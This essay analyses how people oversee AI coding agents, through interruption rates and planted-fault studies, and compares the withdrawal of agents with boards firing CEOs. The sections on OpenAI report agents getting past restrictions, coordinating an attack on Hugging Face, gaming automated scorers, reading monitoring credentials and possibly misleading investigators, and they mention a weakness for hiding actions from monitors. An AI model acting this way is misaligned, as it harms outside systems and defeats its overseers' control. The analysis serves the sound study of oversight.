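Users can also wait until the agent finishes and then tell it to redo the work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their records. The sessions cover more than 700 public software projects and several coding agents. For comparison with Anthropic's study, the researchers calculated how often users objected in the Claude Code sessions alone.

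Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Interruptions made up about 9% of recorded objections. Contested votes are likewise only a small part of activist pressure on companies.

The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which left users little time to interrupt. A faster agent could lower the interruption rate just by finishing before users objected.

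Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In the SWE-chat data, Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The difference matters because a well-timed question lets the user redirect the agent without interrupting it. The results may differ because of the samples, since developers who publish their session records are unlikely to be typical users.

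Users pushed back about as often when agents wrote nearly all the code as they did in other sessions, but the resulting code had more security vulnerabilities. In 41% of the sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that users saved to the project, a practice known as vibe coding. An automated scan found that vibe coding introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. Different kinds of project may explain part of the gap.

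### Two users with the same interruption rate

An interruption rate counts justified and unjustified interruptions together. Two hypothetical users, Hazel and Rowan, each supervise 1,000 turns, 50 of which are faulty, and each interrupts 80 times.

| Invented user | Faulty turns stopped | Sound turns stopped | Interruption rate | Share of faulty turns stopped | Share of sound turns stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
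| Hazel | 40 of 50 | 40 of 950 | 8% | 80% | 4.2% |
| Rowan | 4 of 50 | 76 of 950 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Hazel lets 10 faulty turns through and Rowan lets 46. Rowan stops faulty and sound turns at the same rate, so he would do no worse by interrupting at random. The gap between the last two columns, which corresponds to turnover-performance sensitivity, is about 76 percentage points for Hazel and zero for Rowan.

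A trend in the rate can be just as misleading. If a better version of the agent produces only 25 faulty turns and Hazel stays as alert as before, she stops 20 of them and about 41 sound ones, so her interruption rate drops to 6.1%. The rate would also drop to 6.1% if the agent stayed the same but she became careless and stopped only 20 of the 50 faulty turns, along with 41 sound ones. Boudreaux's warning sign would appear in both cases, but Hazel would have lost some control only in the second.

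Unnecessary interruptions can also do harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out increasingly demanding standards for human oversight. The highest requires people to correct faulty outputs and leave sound ones alone, because intervening can introduce new errors.

A high override rate can reflect a badly designed system, as with hospital software that warns doctors about possibly dangerous prescriptions. If the software gives 100 warnings and 90 are irrelevant to the patient, a doctor who judges every warning correctly overrides 90% of them. If the hospital then removes 80 of the irrelevant warnings, the same doctor overrides 10 of the remaining 20, or 50%, with no change in judgement or authority.

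### Testing people with planted faults

We can tell Hazel from Rowan only if we know which turns are faulty. Usually nobody knows this about real work, so researchers plant faults and count how many of those faults people catch.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The override rate for the same agent is therefore 3% or 39%, depending on what it asks. Most individual actions are probably harmless, so the 97% figure alone does not show that users are careless.

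For the test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. Partway through a coding session, they were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that repeated approvals make people less attentive. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

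Auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automated check that blocks risky actions. Anthropic reported that the check caught 89% of the same dangerous commands, and it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026. Willison (2026), a software blogger, wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the safety of its own product, but agreed that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour.

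Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users may have chosen different modes for different work, so auto mode may not have caused the difference. But the comparison does not support the idea that more human approvals mean less harm.

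The new default will also make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Users who no longer see permission requests cannot reject them, so human rejections could become rarer even if people watch the agent as closely as before. The automated check now oversees the agent on the user's behalf, much as a board oversees the CEO on behalf of shareholders.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether people could find subtler faults. In the study, 36 participants each completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a basic test in two others. In the last two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the test but did not meet all the requirements. The researchers had warned participants that passing the test did not guarantee correct code.

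In one task, the agent wrote a function that calculated a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal the problem. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance was not zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39%. They fixed 27.8% in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second, after learning how their first solutions had performed, though practice may also have helped.

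Participants' confidence hardly changed, averaging 4.17 out of 5 on these tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5. Asking users whether they are in control would therefore be a poor substitute for testing whether they are.

In 65 of the 71 cases (92%), participants checked the agent's work at least once beyond the compulsory test, but in only 35 did a relevant check produce evidence that could expose the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. Two more fixes came from less targeted checks or reading the code, bringing the total to 28. The share of cases in which people checked therefore overstates how often oversight succeeded.

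Self-rated programming skill predicted success better than experience with AI agents did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. So Anthropic's experienced users may interrupt more often without being better at recognising faults.

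A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved just six people, so this result is tentative.

The tasks were also short and low-stakes, and some defects were much harder to find than others. The share of participants who fixed them ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The study shows that confident people can miss faults in an agent's work, but its 39% success rate should not be applied to professional programming.

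*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem may get worse as people use agents more. People who stop doing a task themselves can lose the skills they need to check it, and newcomers may never develop them. If so, override rates could fall because people no longer recognise mistakes. The paper draws on decades of research into automation, but neither experiment with planted faults followed people long enough to test this prediction.

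### How the AI measures compare with the company ones

Each of these measures has a rough counterpart among the company evidence:

| AI measure | Closest company measure | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption rate | Changes of strategy under a CEO who stays | A user can interrupt within seconds and needs nobody else's support |
| Pushback after a turn | Private pressure on a board | The agent can redo the work at once, while a company may take months to change |
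| Rejection of plans or permission requests | Votes against executive pay | A rejection stops the action, while an American pay vote is only advisory |
| Full auto-approval | Giving management a shareholder's proxy | The user can still watch the agent and interrupt it |
| Share of planted faults caught | Turnover-performance sensitivity | Researchers know which work is faulty, while a CEO's results partly reflect luck |

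An interruption usually corrects an agent without removing it, and the same agent often resumes work after the next instruction. A 9% interruption rate is therefore not comparable to the 2% of CEOs whom boards fire each year. Firing a CEO corresponds to revoking an agent's permissions or taking it out of service.

Shareholders and users also face different obstacles to control. A shareholder who challenges a board pays for a contest that mostly benefits others, so owners may put up with a CEO they know to be bad. Stopping a faulty turn takes almost no effort, and the user who does it gets most of the benefit. Users who let faults through therefore probably didn't notice them, as happened in both experiments.

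Replacing a CEO can change a whole company, but a user who interrupts the coding agent does not correct it for anyone else. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many tasks and retrain or redesign the system. If developers fix a fault that thousands of users had been stopping by hand, the interruption rate will fall because people have used their control over the agent, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean they have lost control.

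## How OpenAI withdrew AI agents after incidents in 2026

Withdrawing an AI agent, the counterpart of firing a CEO, means cancelling its permissions or shutting it down. OpenAI did this several times in 2026 after its agents got past their restrictions, and its published accounts of some of these cases show how long each withdrawal took.

### Five steps to withdrawing an agent

Someone has to notice the problem, identify the agent responsible, stop it, confirm that it has stopped and decide whether to restore it. Each party's position determines which of these steps it can take.

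| Step | User | Company deploying the agent | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees only their own sessions | Can check records across its own systems | Can monitor use on its own servers |
| Identify | Usually knows which agent it is | Needs records that link each action to an agent | Can trace the activity to a version of the model |
| Stop | Ends the session | Cancels the agent's passwords and permissions | Shuts down the model |
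| Confirm | Checks that session | Looks for other copies and for access the agent left behind | Also checks versions still in training |
| Restore | Restarts the session | Returns the permissions | Makes the model available again, perhaps with new limits |

OpenAI was the developer, the deploying company and the user of the agents it withdrew in 2026, so it could stop them without anyone else's permission. This should have made them among the easiest agents to withdraw. By contrast, a developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

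### OpenAI's incidents and pauses in 2026

The dates up to July come from OpenAI's technical report and its other published accounts. The autumn dates come from press reports, including IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which covers a lawsuit that the state's attorney general filed on 16 November, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

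| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Some weeks before 20 July | OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-horizon model, then restores limited access |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the agents, but staff let the run continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised service offline, cancels the agents' credentials and restarts its tests |
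| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data |
| 19 July | After another alert, OpenAI begins stopping the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a remaining copy of the main model involved |
| By 18 August | OpenAI has paused some training for two weeks |
| 20 September | An agent gains internet access during a training run, and OpenAI later pauses work on its most capable models |
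| 1 October | OpenAI resumes that work |

### The long-horizon model that came back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions, then posted the results on a public code-sharing website.

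OpenAI could not take back what the model had published, even though it could stop the model. The company quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited the model's work.

After several incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep to its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions rather than each one separately. The monitor can pause a session, and the user then decides whether to continue.

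OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with its new safeguards before restoring limited access. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on its machine. The low rating was partly due to luck, because the command timed out.

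This is a fairly complete example of revocation, because OpenAI noticed the problem, stopped the model, changed it and tested it before bringing it back. But OpenAI did not say when it paused the model, so outsiders cannot tell how long it kept running after the first sign of trouble.

### How long the July attack went unnoticed

The Hugging Face attack began in a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated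 scorer.

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. After the alert on 27 June, the on-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI took the activity for part of the test. The mistake is understandable, since the agents were supposed to be hacking something. The staff could have ended the run but misread the evidence, as boards sometimes misread the evidence about a bad CEO.

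OpenAI intervened on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service. It rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen the message board in late May, but that the leaders handling the July problem did not know the board's significance. They had cancelled the agents' access without confirming that the agents could not regain it.

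Identifying the attackers also took time. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials.

OpenAI's timestamps allow the following calculations:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
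| Alert on 27 June | First stops on 19 July | 22 days |
| Agents regain internet access on 8 July | First stops | 11.7 days |
| First confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data on 11 July | First stops | 8.5 days |
| Alert on 19 July | First stops | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First stops | Shutdown of the remaining copy on 29 July | 10 days |

The agents had been attacking outside systems for more than a week by the time of the last alert. OpenAI's response looks fairly quick when measured from that alert, but much slower when measured from the start of the attacks.

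### Why a late stop is weak evidence of control

OpenAI succeeded in stopping the agents, but only six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. OpenAI had not yet begun stopping agents by then, so something else must have ended those runs.

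The stop did cut short a second intrusion, into OpenAI's own research systems. But agents gained administrator control of a group of machines between the alert and the first stops, and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. One agent completed its assigned challenge three minutes before responders began ending the runs.

A company that eventually stops every misbehaving agent could report a perfect record while preventing very little harm. Similarly, a board that fires its CEO after the company has gone bankrupt has used its legal power too late to help shareholders. How much an agent does between the first warning sign and the stop would be better evidence of control.

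OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been a large improvement, but OpenAI refined the monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so it may do less well on an unfamiliar problem. An alert also has no effect if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as happened on 27 June.

### The September pause and its end

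Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first responded to the attack by pausing training, and that its largest planned training runs remained on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI also introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

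On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. That is far better than the delays in July but four times OpenAI's 30-minute limit, although the limit starts only when someone is paged, which may have been some time after the detection. The allegation is unproven, but if it is right, the weak point had moved from noticing the problem to stopping the agent.

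OpenAI announced a wider pause on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, but did not disclose the restart until 23 October. It said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, while California says it lasted five. OpenAI's figure is consistent with counting from the day of the incident, and California's is close to the count from the announcement.

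Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. In some cases the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI made repairs. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI therefore decided for itself whether the systems were safe enough and when to restart them.

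In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. This is closer to refusing to appoint an agent than to removing one. It is some evidence that OpenAI could reject a model before release, but not that it could withdraw one that customers already relied on. Inc. Russia reported that by mid-November the release of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain too, though OpenAI had not confirmed any connection with the security incidents.

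### Stop mechanisms and obedience

OpenAI has documented several ways to stop agents in its own research systems. Its monitors can page staff at any hour, and the staff can end an experiment. In August it was still building a tool to halt every run of a given type across the company, and another to end tests automatically if nobody answered an alert.

Responsibility is more scattered outside the developer's own systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act, which divides duties among the company that makes the model, the one that builds a product on it and the one that uses the product. Most of the Act's main duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which many agents are not, and lawmakers have delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder for each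 company to know what the others know. The company that notices a problem may therefore be unable to identify its cause or shut down the model.

The July case did not test whether agents obey an instruction to stop, because responders ended the runs instead of asking the agents to finish. The closest evidence concerns other limits. The agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness in the target software, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined the attack. A few refused because they recognised the activity as unethical. Agents also asked each other to pause, and some complied while others ignored the requests.

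Whether models obey limits seems to depend heavily on the setting. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for public products, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and it does not measure how models respond when told to stop.

Ending a run by force requires control of the machines but not the agent's cooperation. On 19 July that control was at risk because agents had read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

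### Incidents without a denominator

OpenAI's own investigators discovered much of what is known about these cases. Researchers from METR and Redwood independently checked the agents' behaviour, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well the company had responded. The evidence for the delays described above therefore comes from OpenAI's account.

The public record is also incomplete. California's complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, of which it had made 27 public. Not all of these were successful attacks. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents.

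*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Average response times leave out cases that nobody has discovered, so the known delays probably understate how long detection takes.

Other developers have had problems too. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But we can't calculate a hazard rate from either the 44 or the 80 unless we know how many agents were running. A rising total might mean that agents were escaping more often, companies were running more of them, or investigators were looking harder.

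OpenAI has begun to let outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material. Outside groups could still find incidents that OpenAI missed, but only in the areas they are allowed to examine.

### Compared with firing a CEO

A company usually has only one CEO, but a developer may have to find thousands of copies of an agent. On 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but six days later they found another copy still running. Stopping every copy may not be enough either, because later agents can use access keys that earlier ones left behind. On 19 July agents running a different model found such keys in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access.

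An agent is much quicker to remove than a CEO, because one responder can end a run without a board vote. But agents also act much faster. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 3,500 a day. At that rate, a 30-minute delay allows about 73 more actions. A month may be a prompt timeline for dismissing a CEO, but it is far too long to take to stop an agent that is breaking into other companies' systems.

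OpenAI also lost relatively little by shutting down the main model in the July case. The model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the company lost research time but no customers. By contrast, the boards Taylor studied acted as if replacing a CEO would be very expensive. Withdrawing an agent that thousands of businesses used every day would be more like replacing a CEO. Those businesses' dependence on the agent could force its developer to restore it, as OpenAI's dependence on its staff forced it to reinstate Altman after firing him.

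People may also depend on agents to investigate other agents. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. A board would not normally ask a CEO it was investigating to write the report, but the researchers could not have covered so much material in that time without AI help.

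Removing an agent does not undo everything it has done. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private collections of code from Hugging Face and copied some of the company's private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could replace the stolen passwords, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of the data. A CEO can also do lasting damage, for example by overpaying for another company. But a large acquisition usually takes months and needs the board's approval, so owners have time to object, while an agent can do irreversible damage before anyone has read the alert.
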